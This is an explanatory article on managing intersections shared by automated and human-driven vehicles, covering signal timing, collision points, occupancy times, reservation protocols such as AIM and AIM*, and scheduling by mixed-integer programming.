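# Managing intersections shared by automated and human-driven vehicles: scheduling through collision points and its effect on throughput

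## How traffic crosses an intersection and what limits the flow

Intersection management is the branch of traffic engineering that deals with who may cross a junction and when, usually by means of traffic signals. *Road Intersection Coordination Scheme for Mixed Traffic (Human-Driven and Driverless Vehicles)* (Ozioko, Kunkel and Stahl, 2022) traces the first signal to 10 December 1868, outside the Houses of Parliament in London, where an operator worked semaphores by hand. Signals still work on much the same principle, letting one stream of traffic move while the streams that would cross its path wait.

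Automated vehicles, which drive themselves and exchange messages with the intersection, make a second method possible. A roadside computer, the intersection manager, can give each of them a reservation, which is permission to follow a set path through the intersection at set times. No light has to change, and a short gap in one stream can be enough to let a single car through from another. Human drivers cannot keep to such a timetable. Yet Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020) say in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* that the changeover to a fully automated fleet could take decades. For a long time, then, an intersection that grants reservations would have to serve human-driven vehicles as well. Some limits on how much traffic it could carry apply whoever is driving.

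### Paths and the points where they meet

An *approach* is the set of lanes on which traffic arrives from one direction. Drivers on each approach can usually turn left, go straight or turn right, and engineers call each of these a *movement*. Where two roads cross, there are four approaches and so twelve movements. Each movement has its own *path* through the intersection, and vehicles can collide where two paths meet.

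Paths can cross, merge into the same exit lane, or diverge from the same entry lane. NCDOT, North Carolina's transport department, calls all of these conflict points. It notes that vehicles can collide there and that they often lose time when drivers slow down or stop to avoid a collision. Zhong and colleagues cite a US survey of crash causes in which 36% of crashes were related to an intersection.

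Counts of the collision points at the same four-way junction differ by a factor of two. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) counts 32: 16 crossings, 8 merges and 8 diverges. Zhong and colleagues give 16, which is the number of crossings alone. Both figures can be derived from a junction of two roads with one lane in each direction, where traffic keeps right. The four straight-ahead paths cross one another at 4 points. Each of the four left turns crosses two straight-ahead paths, which adds 8 points, and left turns from neighbouring approaches cross each other at 4 more. Right turns cross no other path. Each approach splits into three movements and each exit receives three, which makes two diverges per approach and two merges per exit, or 8 of each in total.

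A controller that schedules vehicles can mostly ignore the diverges, because vehicles that separate there were following each other in the same lane and already have a gap between them. That leaves 24 *collision points*, where two permitted paths cross or merge. Many papers also call these conflict points, so readers need to check whether a published count includes diverges. Extra lanes add collision points, and a different layout can remove some. NCDOT counts only 8 conflict points at a roundabout. Most intersections will keep their current layout, though, so the only way left to keep vehicles apart is to have them pass through each collision point at different times.

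### How a signal keeps streams apart

A signal separates groups of vehicles by showing green to a fixed set of movements that can run together, such as both straight-ahead streams on the north–south road, and red to the movements that conflict with them. A *phase* is the part of the signal programme during which one such set has green, and a *cycle* is one complete run through the phases.

Between two conflicting phases there has to be a changeover, and FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older manual that a second edition has since replaced, contains the usual formula for its length. On a level road it is

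changeover = (t + v / 2a) + (W + L) / v

where t is the driver's reaction time, v the approach speed, a the braking rate, W the width of the intersection and L the length of a vehicle. The first bracket is the yellow. It gives a driver who is far enough away time to react and stop, and a driver who is too close to stop time to reach the junction. The second term is the red clearance, a short spell in which the old phase already has red and the new one does not yet have green, so that the last vehicle can get its tail out of the far side. With the customary values of 1 second, 10 feet per second squared and 20 feet, an approach at 30 miles per hour to a junction 70 feet wide needs 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of red clearance.

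FHWA describes the red clearance interval as optional, and agencies that use a standard value choose anything from half a second to two seconds. For scheduling, the length of the interval matters less than the fact that it protects the whole intersection at once. The last car through passes the nearest collision point well before it leaves the intersection, but the signal keeps conflicting traffic out of the whole area until the car has had time to cross all of it.

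Pedestrians also limit how short the green can be. At 3.5 feet per second, a person needs 17 seconds to cross 60 feet, on top of a walk signal that normally lasts at least 7 seconds. Where there is no push button, every cycle has to include this time, even when no one is crossing.

### Headway, lost time and capacity

*Headway* is the time between the front bumpers of two successive vehicles passing a fixed point on the road. When a light turns green on a long queue, the vehicles soon settle into a fairly steady headway. That headway determines the *saturation flow*, the number of vehicles that would pass in an hour if the light stayed green and the queue never ran out. The University of Idaho's teaching page *Saturation Flow Rate and Capacity* gives 1,900 vehicles per hour per lane as a common nominal value, which corresponds to a headway of about 1.9 seconds. Narrow lanes, trucks and turning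 traffic reduce the saturation flow.

No approach gets a whole hour of green. Its *capacity*, the highest flow it can sustain, is therefore

c = s × g / C

with s the saturation flow, g the effective green and C the cycle length. Effective green is the time that traffic really uses. Drivers waste a little at the start, while they react and pull away, and win about as much back on the yellow, when vehicles are still entering, so in practice it comes close to the green on display. What drops out of the cycle altogether is the *lost time*, during which no movement is making use of the junction.

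A signal with two phases, a 90-second cycle and 5 seconds of lost time at each of its two changeovers has 80 seconds of effective green per cycle. If the main road gets 50 of those seconds and the side road gets 30, each main-road lane has a capacity of 1,900 × 50 / 90, or about 1,056 vehicles per hour, and each side-road lane has a capacity of 633. Together, one lane from each road can send 1,689 vehicles per hour through the point where they cross, compared with 1,900 for a single lane with a constant green light. Adding a separate left-turn phase for each road doubles the lost time to 20 seconds and reduces the total to 1,478. A longer cycle would recover some of the loss because changeovers would be less frequent, but vehicles would wait longer at red lights.

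Oregon DOT's *Analysis Procedures Manual* (2025) gives the state's transport engineers a quick test of whether traffic at an intersection exceeds capacity. For each of the two roads, the test takes the pair of conflicting streams with the most traffic per lane, then adds the two pairs together. A total of up to 1,200 vehicles per hour counts as under capacity, and a total above 1,400 counts as over capacity.

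The signal also leaves time unused while the light is green. A 20-foot car at 30 miles per hour covers any one spot on the pavement for a little under half a second, its occupancy time. Because the headway is 1.9 seconds, each spot in a car's path through the intersection is empty for about three quarters of the green, even in the densest flow that human drivers produce. Part of that gap has to stay, since the car behind needs room to brake. But cross traffic can't use any of it as long as the only control is a light for the whole lane. Most of the improvement that researchers hope to get from reservations would come from using these gaps.

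Throughput and delay are two common measures of performance in the literature. *Throughput* is the number of vehicles that cross per hour, and *delay* is the travel time a vehicle loses compared with crossing unhindered. Throughput cannot exceed capacity or demand, so a better controller at a quiet junction reduces delay but does not raise throughput. Definitions of delay vary. The glossary of National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, second edition, counts all additional travel time, whereas the University of Idaho course counts only the time a vehicle spends stopped. An automated vehicle that slows down early to arrive at its reserved time may never stop, so its delay would be zero under the second definition even though it lost time.

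### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive signals

A *fixed-time* (or pre-timed) signal repeats the same green times in every cycle, regardless of how much traffic arrives. It needs no detectors and suits downtown grids, where neighbouring signals must be coordinated.

An *actuated* signal has detectors on its approaches. Each phase begins with a minimum green, and vehicles that pass over the detector extend the green. The phase ends when a set interval passes without another vehicle. If traffic keeps coming while somebody waits on a conflicting approach, the phase ends at a maximum green, typically 40 to 60 seconds on a main road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour or less. A fully actuated signal has detectors for every movement and can skip a phase for which nobody is waiting. A semi-actuated signal has detectors only on the minor road, and the main road stays green until a vehicle arrives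 on the minor road.

*Adaptive* control revises signal timings every few minutes using sensor data. Ordinarily, according to FHWA's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, engineers program the day's timing schedules in advance.

The measured benefit of a new controller depends greatly on which of these types of signal control it is compared with. According to FHWA, fully actuated control works best at an isolated intersection, where fixed-time control tends to be inefficient if vehicles arrive at random. Simulating an isolated intersection with random arrivals therefore puts a fixed-time signal at a disadvantage, and a gain over it is weaker evidence for the new controller than the same gain over an actuated signal.

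### What a controller can expect from each kind of vehicle

Human-driven and automated vehicles take up the same space on the road, and a controller can do very different things with them.

The most obvious difference between human and automated drivers is reaction time. The changeover formula allows 1 second for a driver who half expects the yellow, but a surprised driver takes longer. In a queue, drivers react one after another. Automated vehicles can coordinate by radio and travel in platoons, which are groups with shorter headways than people could safely keep, so more vehicles can cross per second of green. Oregon DOT expects this to raise capacity, especially once connected automated vehicles make up more than 60 to 80% of traffic. The share matters because a short headway requires two suitable vehicles in a row, and such pairs are rare when few vehicles are suitable.

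An intersection manager can schedule an automated vehicle precisely, giving it a time to reach a collision point with only a small allowance for error. For a human-driven vehicle, it can at best estimate a range of arrival times, and it may not know for certain which way the driver will turn. Ozioko and colleagues point out that human drivers and driverless cars also have difficulty predicting what the other will do.

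Automated and human-driven vehicles also differ in what information they can exchange with the roadside. Human drivers get the right of way from lights and signs, automated vehicles from radio messages. A car without a radio provides little more than a signal from a detector in the pavement, while an automated vehicle can report its position, speed and intended exit. A traffic light shows one of three colours to everyone in a lane, whereas a radio message can give a single vehicle a path and a time for every point along it.

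*Unconnected automated vehicles* drive themselves but have no radio link to the intersection. They may drive as precisely as connected ones, but they can neither request nor receive a reservation.

### Deployment in 2026

For an intersection manager, the self-driving cars that the public can ride in today count as unconnected vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened its service to riders in three more American cities in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

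Waymo's cars account for very little of California's traffic. They drove 33.3 million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, according to state regulators' data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). All driving in the state came to 29.5 billion vehicle-miles in June, according to FHWA's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). If traffic was similar in each month of the third quarter, Waymo's share was roughly 0.04%. Other companies' cars would add to that, and the share on some San Francisco streets must be far higher than the state average. Even five times as many Waymo miles would be only about 0.2% of the state's total.

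Waymo's cars also depend on the same signals as other drivers, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. It hit nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that in some cases a car first requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes. That evening the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and shortly before six o'clock the company suspended its service. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though Waymo attributes some of them to ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour. By this account, the cars detect the state of the light themselves, refer uncertain cases to Waymo's staff, and receive no data from the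 signal controller.

Reservations require more than that from a vehicle, and US planners do not yet count on vehicles providing it. The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard US reference for capacity calculations, includes capacity gains for vehicles that drive themselves in any situation, communicate with other vehicles and follow one another cooperatively. No such vehicle was on sale as of 2022. Oregon DOT, in a chapter last updated in July 2025, still tells its analysts to use those gains only in long-range planning, not in near-term work such as traffic impact studies. Reservation control may have been tried on a public road somewhere, but almost no vehicles in everyday traffic could take its commands. Zhong and colleagues also found that, with few exceptions, the designs published by 2020 could not accommodate human-driven vehicles.

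## Collision points and the time a vehicle occupies them

A reservation gives a vehicle part of the junction for a short time. The size of that part, and the time the vehicle needs it, determine how tightly an intersection manager can pack traffic. The time follows from simple geometry. A vehicle blocks a stretch of road from the moment its front bumper enters until its rear bumper leaves, and in between it travels the length of the stretch plus its own length. So

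occupancy time = (L + a) / v

where L is the length of the vehicle, a the length of the stretch and v the speed. A 5-metre car at 12 metres per second (27 miles per hour) blocks a 3-metre stretch for 8/12, or 0.67 seconds. It blocks a 21-metre stretch, about the width of the 70-foot junction used as an example earlier, for 2.17 seconds.

### Dividing the space

The crudest design locks the whole junction for each vehicle. *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory* (Lu and Kim, 2017) describes a less restrictive version, used by several research groups, in which two vehicles may be inside together unless their routes conflict. This takes negligible computation because the manager needs little more than a list of conflicting movements. But it uses space inefficiently, since a car that crosses four other paths keeps all four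 closed for 2.17 seconds, although it blocks each of them for only 0.67 seconds.

Dividing the junction into zones recovers some of that time. If the zones are the four quarters of the 21-metre junction, a car going straight ahead holds each of its two quarters for 1.29 seconds and frees one while it is still driving through the other. In *Distributed conflict resolution for connected autonomous vehicles* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2018), the vehicles allocate such zones among themselves. Each vehicle broadcasts when it expects to occupy its zones, plans a speed that fits its time slot and then broadcasts the new estimate. In a simulation of a four-way junction, this gave lower delay and higher throughput than traffic lights or stop signs. However, a vehicle in a large zone still blocks every collision point inside it, even if it needs only one.

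Dresner and Stone introduced the best-known reservation system, Autonomous Intersection Management (AIM), in 2004. It divides the junction into a grid of small tiles. When a vehicle requests a crossing, the manager simulates it step by step and notes which tiles the vehicle would cover at each moment. The manager refuses the request if another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment. Small tiles follow a car's outline closely, while the corner of a bumper can make a whole large tile unavailable. But Lu and Kim point out that the computation required grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side of the grid. On a 21-metre junction, 1-metre tiles make a grid of 441 and half-metre tiles a grid of 1,764, and a car covers about four times as many of the smaller tiles at every step.

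Lu and Kim calculate the exact ground a vehicle will cover at each instant instead of using a grid. The vehicle sends its length and width along with a list of timed positions and headings, which the manager turns into a series of rectangles. If any of them overlaps a confirmed vehicle's rectangle in both space and time, the manager adjusts the request until the overlap is gone. This avoids rounding error but requires many comparisons. In the basic algorithm, the work grows with the square of the number of confirmed vehicles and the cube of the length of the longest route. An improved version reduces the growth with route length to slightly more than proportional.

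Reserving collision points takes far less bookkeeping. The one-lane junction described earlier has 24 of them, and an engineer can work out their positions in advance from the permitted turns, as the University of Minnesota's *Optimizing intersection control for connected autonomous vehicles* (2018) explains. The manager does not have to divide time into steps, so it can store just a start and an end time for each vehicle at each point. At a junction with one lane for automated vehicles on each approach, Rey and Levin (2018), in *Blue Phase*, count six conflicts on a straight or left-turning path and two on a right turn.

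The weakness of this method is that it depends on vehicles keeping to their paths. A car that swerves around a parked van leaves the points it has reserved and may enter others. Because cars have width, the manager also has to keep a small zone around each point free in practice, called the *collision area*.

The table compares the four methods for the 5-metre car at 12 metres per second. The sizes are illustrative.

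| Unit of reservation | Length | Blocked for | Main waste | Work for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole junction | 21 m | 2.17 s | Points the car has passed or not yet reached | One look-up per pair of vehicles |
| Quarter of the junction | 10.5 m | 1.29 s | Other points in the same quarter | A few time slots per vehicle |
| Tile | 1 m | 0.50 s | Tiles that the car only partly covers | Dozens of tiles per vehicle, for every time step |
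| Collision area | 3 m | 0.67 s | Little, if vehicles keep to their paths | About six time slots per vehicle |

A fine grid can schedule vehicles as tightly as collision points can, because a crossing car has to wait for several tiles to clear, not just one. Collision points mainly reduce computation.

### Buffers and the gap between two vehicles

No vehicle arrives exactly on schedule. To allow for this, the manager adds a *safety buffer*, some extra free time before and after each occupancy. A vehicle can be early or late, so it needs a buffer on both sides. When two vehicles use the same collision area in turn, the one in front may leave late and the one behind may arrive early, so the manager has to add both buffers:

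gap between arrivals = (L₁ + a) / v₁ + b₁ + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are the buffers, and the subscript 1 marks the vehicle that goes first.

For example, a vehicle 5 metres long travelling at 12 metres per second occupies a 3-metre collision area for 0.67 seconds, whether it is automated or human-driven. With a buffer of 0.2 seconds for an automated vehicle and 1.0 second for a human-driven one, two automated vehicles must arrive at least 1.07 seconds apart, an automated and a human-driven vehicle 1.87 seconds, and two human-driven vehicles 2.67 seconds. A vehicle occupies the area for only 0.67 seconds of the longest gap, and the rest is buffer. The mixed gap is almost the same as the 1.9-second headway of a queue moving off at a green light.

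The formula does not include the length or speed of the vehicle behind, so the gap depends on which vehicle crosses first. The required gap is 1.65 seconds when an automated car follows an automated 12-metre bus, but only 1.07 seconds when the bus follows the car.

How large a buffer automated vehicles need is an open question, and researchers have chosen very different values. In *Simulation Comparisons of Vehicle-based and Phase-based Traffic Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2020) kept vehicles a fixed distance apart, 1 metre in most of their simulations. A car at their speed limit of 15 metres per second covers that in 0.07 seconds, a third of the 0.2 seconds assumed above. They considered such precision unlikely in the near future, so they also tried larger distances. With collision-point control at a four-way junction with twelve entry lanes, delay began to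 climb steeply at about 3.4 arriving vehicles per second for a distance of 1 metre, and at about 1.8 for 4 metres. The simulations included only automated vehicles and no right turns.

Levin and Rey (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, work the buffer into the occupancy time itself. According to Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Intersection Coordination with Priority-Based Search for Autonomous Vehicles*, who use the same model, a vehicle holds a point for

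τ = L / v + L / w

L / v is the time the body takes to pass. The w in L / w is the speed at which a stoppage travels backwards through a queue, so L / w is roughly the extra time a following driver takes to react. L / w can be much larger than L / v. In a worked example in *Blue Phase*, vehicles are 17.6 feet long and travel at 44 feet per second, and w is 11 feet per second. Each vehicle passes a point in 0.4 seconds but holds it for 2.0 seconds, the same as the headway of human drivers. Anyone comparing published results for reservation systems therefore needs to check the value of w, because a model can give automated vehicles human reaction times without this being clear from the headline figures.

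### Crossing, merging and following

The gap two vehicles need also depends on the way their paths meet. Vehicles that follow each other in a lane move in the same direction, so the one behind can come up close without touching the one in front. At a crossing, the sides of the cars are in the way too. Yang and colleagues express this in a formula for the length to add to each end of a vehicle:

s′ = (s / 2) / cos(θ / 2) + (W / 2) × tan(θ / 2)

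where s is the required distance between vehicles, W the width of a vehicle and θ the angle between their directions of travel. (They write the last factor as a division by a different tangent, which comes to the same thing.) For two vehicles in the same lane, θ is zero and s′ is simply half the required distance. The next table shows what the formula gives for their cars, which are 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, at their left-turn speed of 10 metres per second.

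| Angle between directions | Time held, 1 m distance | Time held, 4 m distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (following) | 0.50 s | 0.80 s |
| 90° (straight crossing) | 0.72 s | 1.15 s |
| 135° (left turn across oncoming traffic) | 1.10 s | 1.88 s |

Left turns across oncoming traffic need the largest gap because the cars meet partly head-on. The gaps in the table also help explain why signals do well in heavy traffic, even though they waste time at each changeover. During a green phase, most vehicles follow one another at the smallest gap, whereas a manager that alternates cars from different roads has to leave the larger crossing gap between each car and the next.

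Unlike cars that cross paths, cars that merge can still collide after the first has cleared the merge point, because they are then in the same lane and the one behind may be faster. Dresner and Stone's system leaves one second between vehicles that exit by the same lane. Lu and Kim object that the right gap depends on both speeds. Suppose a car finishes a left turn at 10 metres per second, and a car going straight at 15 metres per second reaches the merge point one second after the first has cleared it. The distance between them is 10 metres and shrinks by 5 metres every second, so they collide two seconds later unless one of them changes speed. If the faster car went first, the distance would grow. Lu and Kim therefore cap the speed of the car behind at the exit speed of the car in front.

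Turning lengthens the occupancy time in two further ways. Cars slow down to turn, and the same stretch takes 50% longer to cross at 10 metres per second than at 15. The rear wheels also cut inside the line of the front wheels, so the vehicle sweeps a strip of road wider than its body. The difference is small for a car, but a long bus or truck may sweep part of the next lane, and the manager then has to enlarge the collision area or reserve neighbouring points as well. Vehicle length also adds to the occupancy time. At 12 metres per second, a 12-metre bus needs 1.25 seconds to clear the 3-metre area, compared with 0.67 seconds for a car. The bus needs 2.5 seconds if it turns at 6 metres per second.

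Olsson (2018), in *Integration of Microsimulation and Optimized Autonomous Intersection Management*, accounts for vehicle width more simply, by adding the time a vehicle would take to drive half its own width at its minimum speed. For a car 1.8 metres wide with a minimum speed of 5 metres per second, that is 0.18 seconds, whatever the angle at which the paths cross. This allowance is too long at some collision points and too short at others.

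### The conflict-point model

Once the manager knows the occupancy times, it can look for the best timetable, which Levin and Rey formulate as an optimisation problem. Each vehicle i has a fixed path, a list of the collision points on it, an earliest time at which it can reach the junction, and a minimum and maximum speed. It may wait before the stop line but must keep a constant speed inside the junction. The manager therefore chooses only two times for each vehicle, when it enters and when it reaches its exit. The time tᵢ(c) at which the vehicle reaches any collision point c along the way is found by interpolating between these two times in proportion to distance.

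Working with times instead of speeds allows all the rules to be linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve very efficiently. Occupancy time depends on 1/v, so it is not a linear function of the speed v, but it is a linear function of the time the vehicle takes to cross.

Vehicles from the same lane keep their order, because they cannot overtake. If i is ahead of j, then at every point they share

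tᵢ(c) + τᵢ(c) ≤ tⱼ(c)

so j arrives only after i's occupancy has ended. For vehicles from different lanes, the order is open. At each shared point, either i clears before j arrives or j clears before i arrives:

tᵢ(c) + τᵢ(c) ≤ tⱼ(c)  or  tⱼ(c) + τⱼ(c) ≤ tᵢ(c)

A linear program can't handle the "or", since all its conditions have to hold at once. The standard remedy is a variable δᵢⱼ(c) that can only be 1 or 0, with 1 meaning that i goes first, and a very large constant M:

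tᵢ(c) + τᵢ(c) − tⱼ(c) ≤ (1 − δᵢⱼ(c)) × M

δᵢⱼ(c) + δⱼᵢ(c) = 1

If δᵢⱼ(c) is 1, the right-hand side is zero and j has to wait for i. If δᵢⱼ(c) is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the condition always holds. The equation δᵢⱼ(c) + δⱼᵢ(c) = 1 makes sure exactly one of the two orders applies. A problem of this type, with linear conditions and some variables restricted to whole numbers, is a *mixed-integer linear program*.

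Li and colleagues use a junction with one collision point, 20 metres from every entry and exit. Vehicles drive at 5 to 10 metres per second and occupy the point for 5/v + 0.5 seconds, where v is their speed. Suppose two cars on crossing paths could both enter at time zero. At full speed, each would reach the point after 2 seconds and occupy it for 1 second, so they would collide. If car 1 goes first, car 2 may not reach the point before 3 seconds. Car 2 could enter at once, cross at 6.7 metres per second and clear its exit after 7.25 seconds, or it could enter one second late at full speed and clear its exit after 6 seconds. It clears sooner with the late start partly because a faster car occupies each point for less time.

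The program looks for the timetable with the smallest sum of exit times, which is also the one with the least total delay. In practice, though, a car that has waited at the stop line cannot enter at 10 metres per second, so a delayed car has to slow down early enough to arrive at that speed. Olsson, whose thesis Levin supervised, changed the model so that vehicles accelerate at a constant rate. Distance then grows with the square of time, which would make the model nonlinear, so he optimises 1/√(acceleration) instead of acceleration, which keeps arrival times linear. His derivation assumes that each vehicle starts from rest several hundred feet before the junction, though the vehicles in his traffic simulation don't stop there.

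### Why the choices multiply

A computer can handle the linear conditions easily. Most of the computing time goes into choosing the order of vehicles, because each pair needs a choice at every point they share. Yang and colleagues count 40 collision points at their twelve-lane junction. With one vehicle in each lane, there are 40 conflicting pairs and hence 80 0-or-1 variables. Since δᵢⱼ(c) determines δⱼᵢ(c), this amounts to 40 independent choices, or about a trillion possible combinations. Doubling the traffic to two vehicles per lane quadruples the number of pairs, and therefore of choices, to 160, because each of the two vehicles in one lane can conflict with both in another. Each added choice doubles the number of combinations.

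Most combinations make no sense, for instance those in which a car would have to overtake the one in front. Solvers also rule out large groups of combinations at once, so solving the problem takes less work than checking every combination. The problem is also easier at junctions with fewer conflicts. A T-junction in the same study has 9 collision points, and twelve vehicles there produce 48 variables instead of 80.

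Researchers disagree about whether the 2017 program can be solved fast enough for real traffic. Li and colleagues rule it out for real-time use and propose a faster search that gives nearly as good a timetable. *Blue Phase* reports solving a version of the program in near real time. The number of vehicles may account for much of the difference, since Yang and colleagues cite Levin and Rey's experiments as showing that up to 30 vehicles can be scheduled in real time.

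A manager can stay under such a limit by planning for only part of the traffic at a time. Yang and colleagues tested a version with two lines across each approach. The manager starts planning for a vehicle when it passes the outer line, and can change its timetable until it reaches the inner one, the last place where the vehicle can safely adjust its speed. After that the vehicle's times are fixed, and the manager has to plan the others around them. Moving the outer line further out gives a better timetable but slows the calculation.

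The same either-or choices occur in factories, where jobs pass through several machines that can each handle one job at a time. *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling (2015)* applies this comparison to a system that monitors human drivers and overrides them when two cars are about to be near the same collision point. Checking whether a safe order still exists is again hard because of the number of vehicles and collision points.

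### AIM*: reservations that the manager assigns

A manager that can only answer the requests it gets can make little use of better timetables. Under Dresner and Stone's protocol, each vehicle requests a particular crossing at a particular time, and the manager accepts or rejects the request. In the form that Yang and colleagues describe, the manager tries each request at only two speeds, the highest permitted and the vehicle's current speed. If neither fits, the vehicle slows down and asks again later. Levin and Rey argue that this exchange had "severely limited" the efficiency of earlier reservation systems in simulation.

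In the AIM* protocol, the intersection manager proposes the entry time instead of the vehicle. An approaching vehicle sends the manager its type, its entry and exit lanes, and its current position and speed. The manager calculates the earliest moment the vehicle could enter, runs the optimisation at regular intervals for all the vehicles that have contacted it, and sends each one an entry time and a speed. The vehicle accepts and the manager confirms. The manager can, for example, delay one car by half a second so that two others can pass, a schedule that none of the three would have requested on its own.

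Levin and Rey proved that a collision-free timetable always exists under this model. Vehicles may wait outside the junction, so the manager could, if necessary, send them through one by one.

*Blue Phase* illustrates the gain with a small example in which 23 vehicles wait on four approaches, ten of them on the southern one. The intersection has ten seconds to move them. An optimised green phase serves only the southern approach and moves 5 vehicles. The collision-point model moves 9, from all four approaches, even though each vehicle still holds its points for 2 seconds. Part of the difference comes from an assumption that the signal loses 2 of the 10 seconds to clearance and starting up while the reservations lose nothing. If lane capacity doubles, the signal can serve two approaches and moves 12 vehicles, compared with 17 under the collision-point model, so the advantage falls from 80%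 to about 40%.

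## Reservations and crossing order when every vehicle is automated

The order in which vehicles cross can greatly affect how much traffic an intersection serves, even with the same collision points and safety buffers. Dresner and Stone's original system used *first come, first served*, in which the manager handles requests as they arrive and does not withdraw a reservation to make room for a later request. Much of the research since then has measured how this rule performs in heavy traffic or looked for a better one. In nearly all of this work, every vehicle is automated.

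### The reservation protocol

*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes in detail the six-step exchange between a vehicle and the manager.

1. **Request.** The approaching vehicle estimates when, and at what speed, it will reach the junction. It sends these figures to the manager along with its size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the direction in which it wants to leave. The manager chooses the exit lane.
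2. **Simulated crossing.** The manager first simulates a crossing in which the vehicle accelerates to top speed as soon as it enters. If that does not fit, it tries a constant speed, but only for vehicles that arrive at more than about 10 metres per second, because a slow car would occupy the junction for too long.
3. **Tile check.** The manager checks the tiles under the vehicle and under a small margin around it. They must be free not only at the moment the vehicle covers them but also shortly before and after. On the tiles where vehicles leave the junction, this time margin grows to a full following interval.
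4. **Grant or refusal.** If all the tiles are free, the manager reserves them and sends a confirmation with the start time, the lanes and the acceleration that the vehicle must keep to. Otherwise it sends a refusal that includes the earliest time at which it will consider another request.
5. **Retry.** Before it may ask again, a refused vehicle has to wait half a second or half the time left until its planned arrival, whichever is shorter. A car 3 seconds away waits half a second, a car 0.4 seconds away waits 0.2, and a car standing at the stop line can ask again at once.
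6. **Exit message.** After crossing, the vehicle reports that it is done, and the manager deletes the reservation.

A vehicle can also cancel a reservation that it can no longer keep, or ask to exchange it for an earlier one. It must not enter the intersection without a confirmation, so a lost message delays it but cannot cause a collision.

Early versions of the system jammed for two reasons. The first was that vehicles had to keep a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly, held its tiles for longer, and forced the next car to slow down too. In heavy traffic the reservations eventually grew so long that they filled the computer's memory, so the manager now tries an accelerating crossing first. The second was that cars further back in a lane reserved tiles that the car at the front needed. The front car could not get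 a reservation, so the cars behind it could not use theirs. To prevent this, once the manager has refused a car, it also refuses requests from further back in that lane until the first car has a reservation. It estimates each car's distance from the junction by multiplying its arrival speed by the time left until it arrives.

The manager can change its rule for granting requests at any time, because the rule is separate from the exchange of messages and vehicles have no information about it. To give an ambulance priority, for example, the manager can grant reservations only to vehicles in the ambulance's lane, which also clears the cars ahead of the ambulance. It can also copy a traffic light by confirming each vehicle's request for the next time its lane would have a green light. With the right rule, a reservation system therefore never has to do worse than a traffic light.

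### The 2008 experiments

Dresner and Stone first tested the system in a simple simulator with one lane in each direction, no turns and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour). They compared it with fixed-time signals with cycles of 10 to 50 seconds. At the highest traffic level, about one vehicle per second, more vehicles arrived than any of the signals could serve. Reservations on a two-by-two grid of tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip. Even with the whole junction as a single tile, the system could handle up to about two thirds of that traffic.

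Finer grids sometimes increased delays. With two lanes in each direction, a three-by-three grid gave longer delays than a two-by-two grid, and five by five was worse than four by four. An odd number of tiles puts one row across the centre line, so cars travelling in opposite directions both need that row even though their paths never meet.

The full version had three lanes in each direction, a grid of 24 by 24 tiles and the same speed limit. One vehicle in ten turned, and half of those turned left. With traffic of up to 2.5 vehicles per second, average delay peaked at 0.35 seconds. It was never more than one second above the lower limit, which came from a run where the manager granted every request and vehicles could pass through one another. A rule that made every vehicle stop first, like a stop sign, added about 3 seconds in light traffic and more as traffic grew. Allowing turns from any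 lane raised delay slightly, because turning cars took longer paths over busier tiles.

The conditions favoured reservations. Cars rarely drive through a city junction at 25 metres per second. At that speed, a 5-metre car clears a 3-metre collision area in 0.32 seconds, about half the time it needs at 12 metres per second. Only one vehicle in twenty turned left. The signals used fixed timings, and their delay figures came from the earlier single-lane simulation.

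### How arrival order wastes capacity

First come, first served can go wrong with as few as four cars. Suppose that cars going straight arrive from the north, east, south and west at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. Cars on crossing roads must enter at least 1.07 seconds apart, the gap worked out earlier for two automated cars, while cars from opposite directions can cross together. For simplicity, assume that a car reaches all its collision points as it enters. The points actually lie a few metres apart, which would shift the times by a few tenths of a second.

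| Car from | Arrives | Enters, first come, first served | Enters, north and south first |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.0 s | 0.00 s | 0.00 s |
| East | 0.1 s | 1.07 s | 1.37 s |
| South | 0.3 s | 2.13 s | 0.30 s |
| West | 0.5 s | 1.07 s | 1.37 s |
| Total delay | | 3.37 s | 2.13 s |

The northern car crosses immediately, and the eastern car gets a reservation for 1.07 seconds. The southern car requests a reservation for 0.3 seconds. Its path is clear of the northern car's, but the manager refuses because it would pass only 0.77 seconds ahead of the eastern car, so it waits until 2.13 seconds. The western car makes its request last but crosses before the southern car, because it fits in beside the eastern car. The rule therefore fixes the order in which the manager considers requests, but the cars can cross in a different order.

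Delaying the eastern and western cars by another 0.3 seconds each would save the southern car 1.83 seconds. The manager cannot do this under first come, first served, because it has already granted the eastern car's reservation when the southern car's request arrives. The better order cuts total delay by 37% and frees the junction three quarters of a second sooner, but the eastern car loses its place, arriving second and entering last.

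### Heavy traffic at a single junction

In light traffic, crossing order hardly matters because few vehicles conflict. In *Managing connected and automated vehicles at isolated intersections*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2019) used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show that first come, first served cannot handle high demand when several streams conflict. In their simulations, first come, first served beat an actuated signal while the intersection had spare capacity, but its advantage was insignificant under high demand. Actuated signals are a harder test than the fixed-time signals used for comparison in 2008.

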